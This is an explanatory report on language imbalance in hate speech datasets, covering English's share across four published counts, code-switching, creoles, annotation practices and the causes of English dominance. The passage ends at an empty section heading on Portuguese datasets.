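# English in hate speech datasets: language imbalance, dialects and code-switched text

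## What hate speech datasets are, and what counts as one language

A hate speech dataset is a collection of messages, most of them from social media, that people have read and labelled as hateful or not hateful. Hate speech is language that attacks or demeans people because of a group identity such as religion, ethnicity or gender. It is one kind of abusive language, which also includes insults, harassment and other offensive text. Researchers and companies use the datasets to train detectors, which are models that score or label new messages as hateful or abusive. Large platforms carry hundreds of millions of posts a day, far more than people could read. *Directions in abusive language training data, a systematic review* (Vidgen and Derczynski, 2020) reports that many companies use software to pick out posts for human moderators to review.

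A hate speech detector learns what hate looks like from labelled examples, so the languages of those examples matter. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveys 135 datasets in 36 languages and finds that English is the most common by a wide margin. English also appears in every dataset it lists whose individual messages mix languages. Such counts rely on the language names that dataset makers give their collections, and a name such as "English" or "Portuguese" can cover very different kinds of text.

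### How a dataset is made

Building a hate speech dataset starts with choosing a source of text. Of the 135 datasets that Wang and colleagues examined, 70 drew messages from Twitter, now X. Facebook, newspaper comment sections, YouTube and Reddit were used far less often. Different sources have different groups of writers. Twitter's users, for instance, tend to be younger and wealthier than the general public.

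Next the maker selects messages. Abuse probably makes up less than 1% of what people post, so annotators (the people who do the labelling) would read a hundred messages in a random sample to find one example. Most makers search for abuse instead. In the same survey, 73 datasets used keywords or hashtags, 26 gathered comments from pages or accounts likely to attract hate, and 25 followed particular users. These methods find more abuse than random sampling would. On average, 36.7% of the content in the 63 datasets Vidgen and Derczynski reviewed was abusive. But the methods also narrow the language. A keyword search finds only the listed words in the listed spellings, so the maker's list strongly influences whose hate speech the dataset will contain.

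Annotators follow guidelines on what to count as hateful, and the definitions differ between datasets. Of the 135 datasets, 23 report no definition, 71 use an earlier one and 41 state their own. Some definitions depend on the group under attack, others on the writer's intent, and many on both. The instructions vary just as much. Annotators for one well-known English dataset were told to separate hateful messages from merely offensive ones, while those for a Portuguese dataset were asked whether, in their own opinion, a tweet contained hate speech. Two datasets for a task with the same name can therefore label the same message differently.

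Trained workers or crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, label the data. Crowdworkers labelled about a third of the datasets that Vidgen and Derczynski reviewed. Annotators' backgrounds affect what they notice. For example, Vidgen and Derczynski cite a large English dataset whose annotators came from Venezuela, where most people do not speak English. People outside the project usually cannot check annotators' backgrounds, since 78 of the 135 datasets in the later survey report nothing about them.

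Usually several people label each message, and the dataset's maker has to combine their answers into one label. The most common method is a simple majority vote, which 48 of the datasets use. If two out of three annotators call a message hateful, it is recorded as hateful. Other makers bring in an extra annotator or hold a meeting, and nine datasets drop the messages that annotators disagreed about. A weakness of majority voting is that two annotators who don't know the slang in a message can outvote the one who does.

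### Training a detector and scoring it

After the messages are labelled, the researcher splits the dataset, commonly with 80% of the messages for training, 10% for development and 10% for testing. *Borrowing or Codeswitching?* (Álvarez Mellado and Lignos, 2022) used this split for a collection of Spanish tweets. The model learns from the training set. The researcher uses the development set to compare settings and keeps the test set back until the end, so that the final score comes from messages the model has never seen.

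That score is usually F1, which runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the test part holds 1,000 messages and the annotators labelled 100 of them hateful. The detector flags 80 messages, of which 60 are among the hateful 100 and 20 are harmless. Its precision, the share of flags that are right, is 60 out of 80, or 0.75. Its recall, the share of hateful messages that it caught, is 60 out of 100, or 0.60. F1 combines the two:

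F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 ÷ 1.35 = 0.67

Accuracy alone would make this detector look better than it is. It classifies 940 of the 1,000 messages correctly, but a program that flagged nothing would get 900 right while catching no hate speech, so its recall and F1 for the hateful class would both be zero. Many studies report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the hateful and harmless classes.

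F1 can also mislead, because it depends on how much hate the test part contains. Vidgen and Derczynski point out that if 70% of a dataset is hate speech, a program that flags every message has a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 1. Its F1 is then 0.82, even though it can't tell hateful messages from harmless ones. When hate is rarer, F1 falls. The detector from the example caught 60 of 100 hateful messages and wrongly flagged 20 of 900 harmless ones, for an F1 of 0.67. With the same error rates on 10,000 messages, 100 of them hateful, it would still catch 60 but would wrongly flag 220, and its F1 would drop to 0.32. A gap in F1 between an English dataset and a Hindi one may therefore reflect the share of hate in each as much as any difference in how well the detector reads the two languages.

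A second limit is that the test part comes from the same collection as the training part, so a high score shows only that the detector works on messages from the same platform and the same sort of writer, containing the same keywords. Researchers have to test it on other people's messages to find out how well it works on their language. They call this zero-shot transfer when the detector had no labelled training examples in the language or variety they test.

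### Varieties and creoles

"Variety" is linguists' neutral term for a kind of language. *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling* (Grieve, Bartl and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a population of texts distinguished by factors outside the language itself, chiefly who produced the texts, in what setting and when. By that definition, all of English is one variety. Linguists mostly use the word for something narrower, such as the form of a language that belongs to a particular place or community (British English, for instance). People disagree about whether Scots is a dialect of English or a separate language, and calling it a variety avoids taking a side.

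Grammar alone does not settle whether a variety counts as a separate language. Linguists long treated Luxembourgish as a variety of German. A 1984 law declared it the national language of Luxembourg, and a 2023 reform added that status to the constitution. In *Variation is the Norm*, Lutgen, Plum and colleagues (2026) use the case to argue that languages and varieties are categories that people create to group ways of speaking and writing. Some of their criteria concern structure and spelling, but most concern matters such as law, schooling, the number of speakers and speakers' views of their language.

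A creole, such as Haitian Creole, is a full language that grew out of contact between speakers of different languages, often along trade routes or under colonial rule. The language that supplied most of a creole's vocabulary is its lexifier, which for Haitian Creole is French. *SERENGETI* (2022), a paper on language models for Africa, classes Nigerian Pidgin as a creole too, despite its name. Its lexifier is English, so English readers can partly recognize a greeting such as "How you dey?" ("How are you?"), even if they could not have produced it themselves.

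That resemblance has harmed creoles. *What a Creole Wants, What a Creole Needs* (Lent, Ogueji and colleagues, 2022) traces how outsiders long dismissed them as degenerate dialects of their parent languages, and how the stigma still keeps many of them out of schools. As a result, creoles often have no standard spelling. Dataset makers risk filing a creole under its lexifier, for example by including Nigerian Pidgin as bad English. The opposite mistake is also possible. Wang and colleagues mention Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, alongside creoles, but that classification is open to dispute.

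### Borrowing and code-switching

Words from another language can appear in a sentence through borrowing or code-switching. In borrowing, speakers take a word into their own language and use it as they would any other. A Spanish speaker who writes *comprar online* ("to buy online") need not know any English. Code-switching is the use of two or more languages in one message or conversation. Álvarez Mellado and Lignos give the example "I got it, but prefiero usar mi Dell para cosas sencillas" ("I'd rather use my Dell for simple things"), which only someone with a working command of both languages would write. *A Survey of Code-switched Speech and Language Processing* (2019) notes that many papers use the term code-mixing for the same thing.

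Some words could count as either English or borrowings, so annotators need a rule for labelling them. An earlier team working on the same Spanish tweets told annotators to label a word as a borrowing if a grandparent who spoke only one language would recognise it, but they applied the rule unevenly. Álvarez Mellado and Lignos replaced it with checks against dictionaries and Wikipedia headwords, and found 6,819 English words and 2,857 borrowings in 9,500 tweets. The most common borrowings were mostly from English. Counting all the borrowings as English would have raised the number of English words by about 40%. They warn that measures of language mixing, such as the code-mixing index, are not a sensible way to compare datasets that draw the line between English words and borrowings differently.

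Linguists often describe a code-switched sentence as a frame with insertions. The matrix language supplies the grammar, and the embedded language supplies the inserted words or phrases. *A Survey of Code-switching* (Doğruöz, Bullock and colleagues, 2023) quotes an example from earlier work, "This is a good baile!", in which the matrix language is English and the embedded language is Spanish (*baile* is a dance party). A single inserted noun like this may be only a borrowing. The survey's English–Afrikaans example, "I love Horlicks maar hier's niks" ("but there's nothing there"), is harder to analyze this way, because each clause keeps to its own language and neither frames the other. The survey reports that different methods of finding the matrix language agree reliably only on simple insertions. The matrix-language idea nonetheless dominates computing research on code-switching.

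People also switch between varieties of what most would call a single language. *The Decades Progress on Code-Switching Research in NLP* (Winata, Aji and colleagues, 2022), a survey of the field, covers several papers on writers who switch between Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written form, and the Arabic of their own region. A dataset labelled only "Arabic" would not show whether it contains this kind of switching.

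The important distinction for datasets is whether languages are mixed within a message or only across messages. A code-switched dataset contains individual messages that mix languages, such as tweets that combine Hindi and English. A mixed-language dataset contains messages in several languages, each written in one language. Wang and colleagues give the example of a collection with some comments in Estonian and others in Russian. An engineer can sort these comments by language and send each group to a detector for that language. A tweet that is half Hindi and half English can't be sorted this way, and a detector that has learned from the two languages separately may not have been trained on messages that combine them.

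### What a language label can hide

Grieve and colleagues argue that any collection of texts represents some variety of language, even when nobody knows which. Often the only clue is a label like "Spanish", which can give little information. The tweets that Álvarez Mellado and Lignos worked on came from a general Spanish collection whose makers had used software to identify the language and had no interest in language mixing. It included a significant number of tweets that switch between Spanish and English. It also does not record where the writers lived, so a user cannot tell Mexican Spanish from the Spanish of Madrid. Location could have helped, but dataset makers seldom use it. Wang and colleagues counted five datasets out of 135 whose makers filtered messages by location. Their table lists "Brazilian Portuguese" and "Portuguese" separately, and the second label does not name a country.

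Language labels are sometimes wrong. Lutgen and colleagues found that sentences tagged as Luxembourgish in two large collections of web text were often German, Dutch or French. This error is especially likely for small languages with large, similar neighbours.

Even when a dataset is correctly labeled as English, much of its hateful content may come from very few people. One of the most cited English datasets, which Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy published in 2016, contains thousands of tweets labeled for racism and sexism. According to later research that Vidgen and Derczynski describe, two users wrote 70% of the sexist tweets and one user wrote 99% of the racist ones. A detector can score well on such data by learning the habits of these three people. Most of the datasets that Vidgen and Derczynski reviewed include no information about who the writers were.

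## How much of the data is English, and whether the share is falling

In four published counts, English accounts for between 39% and 61% of hate speech datasets, and no other language exceeds 16%. The counts differ because the researchers searched in different places and kept different kinds of dataset. One team reports that the English share has fallen steadily since 2016, but another, with a longer list of datasets, reports no decline.

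### Four counts

In the oldest count, from 2020, English accounted for 25 of 63 datasets (40%), followed by Arabic with six, Italian with five, and German and Hindi-English with four each. Russian, Farsi and Dutch did not appear. Vidgen and Derczynski, who made the count, searched two databases of academic papers and a preprint archive for datasets labelled for any kind of online abuse. They included a dataset only if a conference or journal had accepted the paper and other researchers could obtain the data. When a paper released data in several languages, they counted each language separately. They also set up the Hate Speech Data Catalogue, a public website that later researchers have used as a starting point. A 2021 survey of 64 datasets reported a bias toward English too.

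Yu, Sen and colleagues (2024) compiled by far the longest list in *The Unseen Targets of Hate*. They searched three academic databases for papers published up to March 2022 and narrowed 2,533 matches to 341 papers, which introduced 492 datasets. They included datasets whether or not the data was available, and only 51% were available. English accounts for 298 of the 492, or 61%, which they round up to "almost two-thirds" in their discussion. Arabic is next with 37, then Spanish with 29 and Russian with 25. Hindi-English is a separate category, with 17.

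Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *From Languages to Geographies*, chose eight languages in advance because of their large presence on social media: Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish. They gathered candidate datasets from the catalogue, the 2021 survey and a separate Google search for each language. They kept only datasets that were documented, that they could access, and that dealt specifically with hate speech. Of the 75 they kept, 29 are English (39%) and 12 are Arabic (16%).

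Wang and colleagues also began with the catalogue, but accepted datasets in any language and of any kind of abusive text. Because the catalogue has few entries after 2023, they also searched Google Scholar in January and February 2025 for work from 2023 onward. They combined English keywords such as "hateful" and "harassment" with "dataset", and checked only the first three pages of results. Of their 135 datasets, 55 are English. Italian and German are next with eight each, followed by Arabic and Brazilian Portuguese with five each, while Chinese, which has over a billion speakers, has one.

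| Count | What it includes | Datasets | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vidgen and Derczynski | Any abusive language, available data only | 63 | 25 (40%) |
| Yu and colleagues | Hateful communication, data available or not | 492 | 298 (61%) |
| Tonneau and colleagues | Hate speech only, available data, eight chosen languages | 75 | 29 (39%) |
| Wang and colleagues | Any abusive language, mainly public data | 135 | 55 (41%) |

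English shows no sign of having lost its lead in a newer review. Shahi and Majchrzak (2025), in *Defining, Understanding, and Detecting Online Toxicity*, examined 140 publications covering 32 languages and report that English appears "over a hundred times". They don't give an exact number, and because a publication can cover several languages, the figure can't be converted into a share comparable with the four above.

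### English-only datasets and datasets with any English

The 41% in the last row of the table covers only datasets that Wang and colleagues list as English. English also turns up elsewhere in their list. All nine code-switched datasets contain it. So does the one they label Hinglish. One of the mixed-language datasets contains Singlish, the English-based variety spoken in Singapore, alongside Malay and Tamil. Adding these gives a second figure:

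English only: 55 ÷ 135 = 41%

Any English: (55 + 9 + 1 + 1) ÷ 135 = 66 ÷ 135 = 49%

The first figure is the share of datasets built for English alone. The second is the share that would expose a detector to at least some English, or to a variety built largely from English words. It counts a dataset with a little English the same as one with a lot. It also depends on whether Singlish counts as English, but leaving Singlish out lowers it only slightly, to 65 of 135 datasets (48%).

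The 49% is probably too low because it is based on language labels. A collection labelled "Spanish" can contain tweets that switch into English, as Álvarez Mellado and Lignos found in the one they examined. Nobody has checked all 135 datasets for such switching.

### Why the totals differ

The similarity between the 39% that Tonneau and colleagues report and the 41% from Wang and colleagues is largely a coincidence, because the first is English's share of datasets in eight languages and the second is its share of datasets in 36. Leaving out languages such as Italian, Croatian and Korean shrinks the total without removing any English datasets, so English should have a larger share in the eight-language count.

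Restricting the longer list to the same eight languages, with Levantine Arabic, Mexican Spanish and Brazilian Portuguese counted under their parent languages, leaves 90 datasets, of which 55 (61%) are in English. On this like-for-like comparison, the two teams' figures for the English share differ by 22 percentage points.

Much of that gap seems to come from where Tonneau and colleagues looked. They report how many candidates each source added:

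| Source of candidates | All eight languages | English | English share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate Speech Data Catalogue | 80 | 52 | 65% |
| Added from the 2021 survey | 20 | 16 | 80% |
| Added from Google searches | 43 | 7 | 16% |
| All candidates | 143 | 75 | 52% |

The Google searches covered three pages of results for Indonesian or Turkish, the same as for English. They added only datasets that the first two sources had missed, and those sources already covered English well. English makes up 65% of the candidates from the catalogue alone, close to its 61% share in the restricted version of the longer list. The two figures are similar, as expected, since both are based mainly on the same catalogue.

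The rules for keeping a dataset account for the rest of the drop in English's share, from 52% of candidates to 39% of the final list. They excluded 46 of the 75 English candidates (61%), but 22 of the 68 in the other seven languages (32%). The main reason for exclusion was that a dataset covered toxic or offensive language in general rather than hate speech. This suggests that English's lead is larger in abusive language as a whole than in hate speech narrowly defined. The second reason was availability, which greatly reduced the number of datasets for some smaller languages. Half of the Indonesian datasets that Tonneau and colleagues identified, and 38% of the Portuguese ones, were unavailable.

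Researchers often check new lists of datasets against old ones, so a dataset that the early lists missed can easily be left out of later ones, and agreement between lists is weaker evidence than it looks. For example, *HatePRISM* (2025), a review of platform policies and hate speech research, chose 38 dataset papers and checked the choice against established repositories and Vidgen and Derczynski's survey.

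Searching mainly in English makes this worse. Yu and colleagues considered only publications written in English, and acknowledge that they may have missed relevant work from conferences held in other languages. *Beyond Catalogue Counts* (2026), which covers language technology in general, searched academic papers for mentions of datasets in languages that the usual catalogues barely cover. It relied mostly on papers in English, and so describes its inventory as a conservative lower bound. It also found a significant number of datasets that are described in papers but not openly available. If hate speech datasets follow the same pattern, all four counts overstate the English share by an unknown amount.

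### Counting posts instead of datasets

Counting datasets gives small and large ones the same weight, though those in Vidgen and Derczynski's review ranged from 469 posts to 17 million. Counting labelled posts instead would seem to solve this problem.

Tonneau and colleagues counted the labelled posts in datasets for eight languages. English has 623,272 of about 1.5 million posts, or 41%, which is close to its 39% share of the datasets. Arabic comes second with 478,326, or 32%, but 403,688 of those posts come from a single dataset of tweets from Jordan. Without that dataset, Arabic would drop to 7% and English would rise to 56%.

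One team's project can therefore heavily affect a count of posts, and here it makes the imbalance look milder than it is for most purposes. Four hundred thousand tweets from Jordan are of limited use for building a detector for Moroccan Arabic, and of no use for one in Turkish.

English data is so plentiful that researchers who compare languages sometimes discard most of it. *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026) used about 10,000 English posts, half of them hateful, out of 360,494 available, and cut the other large collections to the same size. The aim was to prevent English and German from coming out ahead simply because they had more training data.

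### Whether the share is falling

Tonneau and colleagues report that the English share of datasets in the eight languages they cover fell steadily from 100% in 2016 to 39% in 2023. Wang and colleagues looked for the same decline but found that the proportion of English datasets in their list was stable across all years with more than three datasets. Wang and colleagues suggest that different search scopes and methods may explain the disagreement.

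Another likely explanation is that the two teams measured different things. Wang and colleagues compared the datasets published within each year. Tonneau and colleagues probably counted all datasets published up to each year. They do not say so, but the 39% they give for 2023 is also the English share of their whole collection.

English's cumulative share of datasets can keep falling even when its share of new ones stays the same. Suppose that a field begins with four datasets, all English, and then gains ten a year, four of them English. English makes up 40% of new datasets every year from the second onward, but its share of all datasets to date falls from 100% in the first year to 57% in the second, 50% in the third and 43% by the eighth.

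The starting figure of 100%, for 2016, is also based on very few datasets. Wang and colleagues list three for that year. Two are English, both by Zeerak Waseem (one with Dirk Hovy), and they share 2,876 tweets. The third is a German dataset about the European refugee crisis. Tonneau and colleagues cite the German dataset as a 2017 paper, which would keep it out of their total for 2016. Counting it in 2016 would lower the English share from 100% to 67%.

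Wang and colleagues do not print the yearly shares, but their table of languages gives a year for every work. Tallying it produces the following:

| Year | Works listed | English only | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| 2017 | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 2018 | 19 | 6 | 32% |
| 2019 | 19 | 7 | 37% |
| 2020 | 21 | 10 | 48% |
| 2021 | 15 | 9 | 60% |
| 2022 | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| 2023 | 15 | 7 | 47% |
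| 2024 | 12 | 1 | 8% |

(The tally counts a work once for each language it covers, even if it supplied two datasets in that language, so it comes to fewer than 135. It also omits 2025, for which the table has a single work.)

From 2018 to 2023 the share goes up and down with no clear direction, which supports Wang and colleagues' description of a stable proportion. The 2024 figure is hard to reconcile with that description, since only one of that year's 12 works is in English alone. Four others contain some English, three because they are code-switched and one because it includes Singlish. A dozen works from one year are weak evidence, especially as the list relies on the first few pages of search results from 2023 onward. But if a fuller search produced a similar figure, it would be the first real sign of a fall since 2018.

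The other two counts also suggest that the English share dropped early and then changed much less. Yu and colleagues report that almost all datasets were in English before 2017, but they found only 23 from those years. Even if all 23 were in English, English would account for 275 of the 469 datasets published between 2017 and March 2022, or 59%. They also report that each year after 2018, datasets outside the five most common languages were almost as numerous as those in English, although the number of English datasets also kept rising. Vidgen and Derczynski put the English share at 40% in early 2020, and Wang and colleagues found 41% five years later, using a similarly broad definition of abuse and many of the same sources.

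### Multilingual datasets from 2025 and 2026

Recent datasets often cover several languages at once, so the English share depends more on how people count. *A Survey of Machine Learning Models and Datasets for the Multi-label Classification* (2025) lists 28 datasets for training English detectors that can give one message several labels. Of these, 20 are entirely English and eight are multilingual with an English part. Those eight could count as English datasets, as multilingual ones, or as a separate dataset for each language.

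*Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (2026) describes MFTCXplain, a collection of 3,000 tweets, of which 1,067 are in Portuguese, 704 in English, 621 in Italian and 608 in Persian. English makes up 23% of the tweets, but a count of datasets containing English would include the whole collection.

A single large release can noticeably change the English share. Adding AfriHate, a 2025 collection for 15 African languages, to Wang and colleagues' list would lower the share from 41% to 40% if it counted as one dataset, or to 37% if it counted as 15.

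According to *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026), 85 of 242 datasets for testing multilingual language models (35%) are translations from English. A translated test keeps the topics and assumptions of the English original, so it is weak evidence of what people write in the target language.

Those 242 datasets cover language technology in general. The problem is probably smaller for hate speech, where most datasets consist of messages that people posted. Of the 46 non-English datasets that Tonneau and colleagues kept, only seven are synthetic, meaning their text was made for the dataset. The other 39 come at least mainly from Twitter and other real sources.

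## Why dataset makers end up with English

Most steps in building a hate speech dataset are easier in English because the word lists, software and workers that the usual methods need already exist. A team working in Hausa or Twi has to find or make many of them first. Researchers have documented these obstacles, but nobody has measured how much each one adds to English's lead. The obstacles also can't explain why English is so far ahead of languages such as German, which have good tools. The usual explanation is that English datasets bring researchers more attention, but the evidence for this is indirect.

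### Finding hateful messages

Twitter, the source for 70 of the 135 datasets in the survey by Wang and colleagues, has far more text in English than in most other languages. In a complete record of one day in September 2022, Tonneau and colleagues counted about 116 million tweets in English, 27 million in Spanish and 19 million in Arabic. But a typical dataset needs only thousands of messages, and 11 of the 12 Arabic datasets that Tonneau and colleagues kept came entirely from Twitter. A shortage of text is therefore unlikely to explain why the larger languages have fewer datasets than English.

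Smaller languages are harder to search for. In *AfriHate*, Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025) collected tweets in 15 African languages and labelled them as hateful, abusive or neutral. They report that Twitter's data service could filter tweets by language for only two African languages, Amharic and Tigrinya. For the others, they had to search by keyword, hashtag, user account and location.

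Keyword searches, which 73 of the 135 datasets used, need a list of slurs, and English lists are easy to find. To find out which groups were targeted in 15 English datasets, Yu and colleagues started from 51 terms that earlier researchers had picked from more than 750 on Hatebase, a public website. Muhammad and colleagues also used Hatebase, but had to ask native speakers for more words. They then contacted social media influencers, who asked their followers to submit others through an anonymous form. They ended up with 626 keywords for Kinyarwanda and 36 for Swahili.

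Even a good keyword list can return the wrong messages. In a trial run, most of the Hausa tweets were harmless, partly because some keywords are insults only in certain regions. *Aboki*, for example, means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south. For eight of the languages, annotators had to pick out likely abusive tweets from a pool before labelling began. Native speakers collected all the Kinyarwanda and Twi tweets by hand.

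The next step is to remove messages in other languages. Existing software often misidentifies African languages on social media, where people mix languages and may write a single language in more than one script. Muhammad and colleagues trained their own language identifier, first on text in 511 languages and then on labelled social media posts. Annotators still found tweets in the wrong language, which the team discarded.

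Some dataset makers also use an existing detector to choose messages, keeping those that score above a threshold. The best-known is Perspective, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores text for toxicity, a broad term for rude or harmful language. It covers 18 languages, but not equally well. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, cite a test in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 out of 1 and the same insult in English scored 0.97. With a threshold of 0.7, which some researchers have used, a dataset maker would keep the English insult but discard the Hindi one. The errors don't always favour English, since Perspective rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. Only seven of the 135 datasets used a model's scores to choose messages, so the practice can explain very little of the imbalance.

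### Finding people to label them

At least 29 of the 135 datasets used crowdsourcing, which depends on a website that has workers who read the language. Muhammad and colleagues found no annotators for their languages on Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific, two of the most common sites. Instead, they recruited and trained three to eleven native speakers for each language and appointed another to check the quality of the work.

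Crowdsourcing makes it easy to hire annotators for an English dataset, which makes the dataset easier to finish. But the annotators may not be suited to the task, as the earlier example of annotators from Venezuela suggests, and their labels may not be good.

Most of the evidence for these obstacles comes from one project, on languages with unusually little software and few online workers. A team working in German or Italian would face fewer of them. Yet Wang and colleagues list about seven times as many datasets in English as in either language, so something besides practical difficulty must be drawing researchers to English.

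### Why researchers choose English

Yu and colleagues suggest that researchers have practical and professional reasons to work in English. Labelling is expensive in any language, but a new language may also require new word lists and software. An English dataset has more potential users, so it brings its makers more attention. Yu and colleagues present this as an argument and did not compare the costs of datasets or ask researchers why they chose a language.

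In a review of 492 datasets, researchers at US institutions had helped to create 135 (27%), and those in India and the UK had helped to create 57 each. For every language except English, most datasets come from countries where that language is official. Bengali datasets come mainly from Bangladesh, for instance, and Russian ones from Russia. English is the most common choice even among researchers in countries where it has no official status.

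The number of American and British researchers can't fully account for the English lead. At most 192 datasets in the review have an American or British contributor. Even if all of those were in English, researchers elsewhere would have made at least 106 of the review's 298 English datasets without an American or British partner. The true figure is probably well above 106, because American and British teams also build datasets in other languages. Some of the researchers elsewhere work in other countries where English is an official language, such as India and Canada.

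This pattern is consistent with English datasets attracting more attention, but it has other possible explanations. Researchers may choose English to compare their results with earlier work, or because it is the language they share with their co-authors. International teams have made a quarter of the datasets published since 2017.

Citation counts give some support to the idea that English datasets reach more people. Jiang and Zubiaga (2024), in *Cross-lingual Offensive Language Detection*, list 82 datasets that researchers have used to transfer detection from one language to another, and group them into bands by number of citations. Of the 12 they date to 2017, five are in English. The two most cited of these fall in bands with upper limits of 2,200 and 1,550 citations, while none of the seven in other languages has reached 500. However, being in English doesn't guarantee citations, since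 one of the five has fewer than 100. The most cited English datasets may also owe their lead partly to being early and large.

Reusing English data also takes much less work than collecting new data in another language. *Comparison of Modern Multilingual Text Embedding Techniques for Hate Speech Detection Task* (2026) tests ways of representing text in three languages. It uses 360,493 English comments that others had already pooled from many public datasets, but its Lithuanian data comes from a newly built collection.

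### Datasets that disappear

Publishing a dataset does not guarantee that other researchers can get it. The heavy losses that Tonneau and colleagues found in Indonesian and Portuguese amount to just three datasets in each language. They name the missing datasets for every language, which makes it possible to compare the losses:

| Language | Kept | Could not obtain | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
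| Indonesian | 3 | 3 | 50% |
| Portuguese | 5 | 3 | 38% |
| English | 29 | 5 | 15% |
| Spanish | 7 | 1 | 13% |
| German | 7 | 1 | 13% |
| Arabic, French and Turkish | 24 | 0 | 0% |
| All eight languages | 75 | 13 | 15% |

English lost the same share of its datasets as the eight languages together. If all 13 missing datasets were restored, English would have 34 out of 88, or 39%, the same share as it has without them. The losses badly affected Indonesian and Portuguese, but they do not explain the English lead in this survey.

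Datasets can be unavailable for several reasons. Of the 251 that Yu and colleagues classed as publicly available, 21 had wrong or expired links. Some makers release only tweet IDs, so anyone who wants the text has to download it from Twitter, which no longer gives academics free access. Tweets that their authors have since deleted are lost from the dataset. Other makers withhold their data, and Wang and colleagues cite four papers whose authors did so because they feared misuse.

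Datasets that other people already use are more likely to survive, or are at least easier to find. Jiang and Zubiaga report that 66 of their 82 datasets (80%) are publicly accessible, compared with 51% in the review by Yu and colleagues. The difference is partly due to selection, because Jiang and Zubiaga's list includes only datasets that another study had used.

### How searches exaggerate the gap

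Some of the imbalance comes from how researchers count datasets. *Beyond Catalogue Counts*, by Zhiyin Tan and Changxu Duan, shows how much catalogues of language datasets in general can miss. Their search of research papers found 609 datasets in 53 of the 141 widely spoken languages that had few or no entries in two major catalogues. The catalogues listed 34 Indonesian datasets, while the search found 196. For Nepali the figures were zero and 30, and for Nigerian Pidgin zero and 16.

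One of the catalogues relies on dataset makers to submit their own work, which they usually do when they publish at certain conferences, so a team that publishes elsewhere may never appear in it. The English search terms that Wang and colleagues used would also miss an Indonesian paper on *ujaran kebencian* ("hate speech") unless it had an English title or summary. Tan and Duan found several important Indonesian datasets that researchers had first described in Indonesian.

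Better searching would probably narrow the gap without closing it, because catalogues miss English datasets too. Tan and Duan's first, unchecked search on the 200 most widely spoken languages returned 7,299 possible mentions of datasets. The 141 poorly catalogued languages had returned only 812 at the same stage, which suggests that the other 59, including English, account for almost 90% of the mentions.

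### How English data leads to more English data

Once English datasets exist, people use them to build detectors and tests, which attract further research. The best-documented example is Perspective, a detector that grew out of a collaboration between Jigsaw and Wikimedia, the organization behind Wikipedia. Researchers adopted it widely because it was free, fast and easy to use. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study it. Once it was part of standard tests, later researchers had good reason to keep using it so they could compare their results with earlier ones.

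Some researchers used Perspective's scores as the labels for new datasets, trained models on those labels and then used Perspective again to grade the models. A model that copied Perspective's mistakes would score well. Perspective will close on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, but the datasets and models built with it will remain in use.

Jigsaw also ran public competitions. In 2020 it asked teams to build a detector for several languages using only English training data, and 1,621 teams took part. None of the other 23 contests that Jiang and Zubiaga list had more than 145 teams. Detoxify, the most popular open alternative to Perspective, was trained on data from three Jigsaw competitions and covers only seven languages.

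Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured how strong this cycle is. Because they focus on how it spreads errors, its effect on the choice of language is an inference. If the cycle were the main influence, English should make up a growing share of new datasets. The yearly figures from Wang and colleagues show no such growth since 2018, which suggests that other influences have been at least as strong.

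### Shared tasks and community projects

One of those forces is the shared task, a contest in which organizers release a labelled dataset and invite teams to build detectors for it. The organizers find the slurs and annotators, and the contest gives the dataset immediate users. In Europe, regular contests have produced datasets in German, Italian and Polish. In India, the HASOC series began in 2019 with Hindi, German and English, and later added Tamil, Malayalam and Marathi. *A Breadth-First Catalog of Text Processing, Speech Processing and Multimodal Research* (2025) also lists HASOC contests from 2023 in Assamese, Bengali, Bodo, Gujarati and Sinhala.

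Shared tasks also often add to the English total. Jiang and Zubiaga list 24 from 2018 to 2023, of which 15 include English alongside other languages, and their list is not meant to cover English-only tasks. HASOC included English every year. Its 2019 English dataset had 5,852 posts, compared with 4,665 in Hindi and 3,819 in German.

Several recent contests give English a much smaller part:

- **Dravidian languages (2025).** *cantnlp@DravidianLangTech2025* (2025) describes an entry to a contest on hate speech in languages of southern India, which covered speech as well as text.
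- **Nepali (2026).** A contest on hateful memes supplied 1,335 images, by the figures in *TeamHerald@CHIPSAL 2026* (2026). Another entry, *ZeroR@CHiPSAL 2026* (2026), notes that the text in them often mixes Nepali and English.
- **Twenty-two languages (2026).** *SemEval-2026 Task 9* (2026) covers online polarization, meaning hostility between social groups. This is not the same as hate speech, but the labels include vilification and dehumanization. Figures in *YEZE at SemEval-2026 Task 9* (2026), from one of the teams, show that only 4,834 of the 105,262 messages are in English (under 5%), less than half as many as in Swahili.

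A language can remain short of data even after a contest has included it. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation*, a survey from March 2026, still describes Assamese, Bodo, Sinhala and Tamil as short of data, though all four had featured in the HASOC contest.

Researchers who speak a language can also collect kinds of hate speech that English datasets are likely to miss. *BhashaSutra* (2026), a survey of Indian language resources, lists a 2025 collection as the first curated Hindi dataset on caste hatred. Experts and a language model shared the labelling, an approach that could make datasets in other languages cheaper if the model understands the language well enough.

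AfriHate is the largest recent example of a project led by speakers of the languages it covers, but it does not have enough data to train a detector for every one of them. The Swahili part has 3,974 hateful tweets, while the Yoruba part has 150 and the Zulu part 147. Other researchers have still begun to build on it, much as earlier researchers built on the first English datasets. Within about two months of its release, *AfroXLMR-Social* (2025) was using AfriHate to test language models adapted to African social media.

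## Brazilian and European Portuguese

Surveys of hate speech datasets list several for Brazilian Portuguese but none specifically for European Portuguese. Collections from Portugal exist, and two described in 2024 together hold about as many labelled messages as all the Portuguese datasets that Tonneau and colleagues kept. However, the main experiment on those two collections does not show how well a detector trained only on Brazilian messages would work in Portugal.

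### What the labels hide

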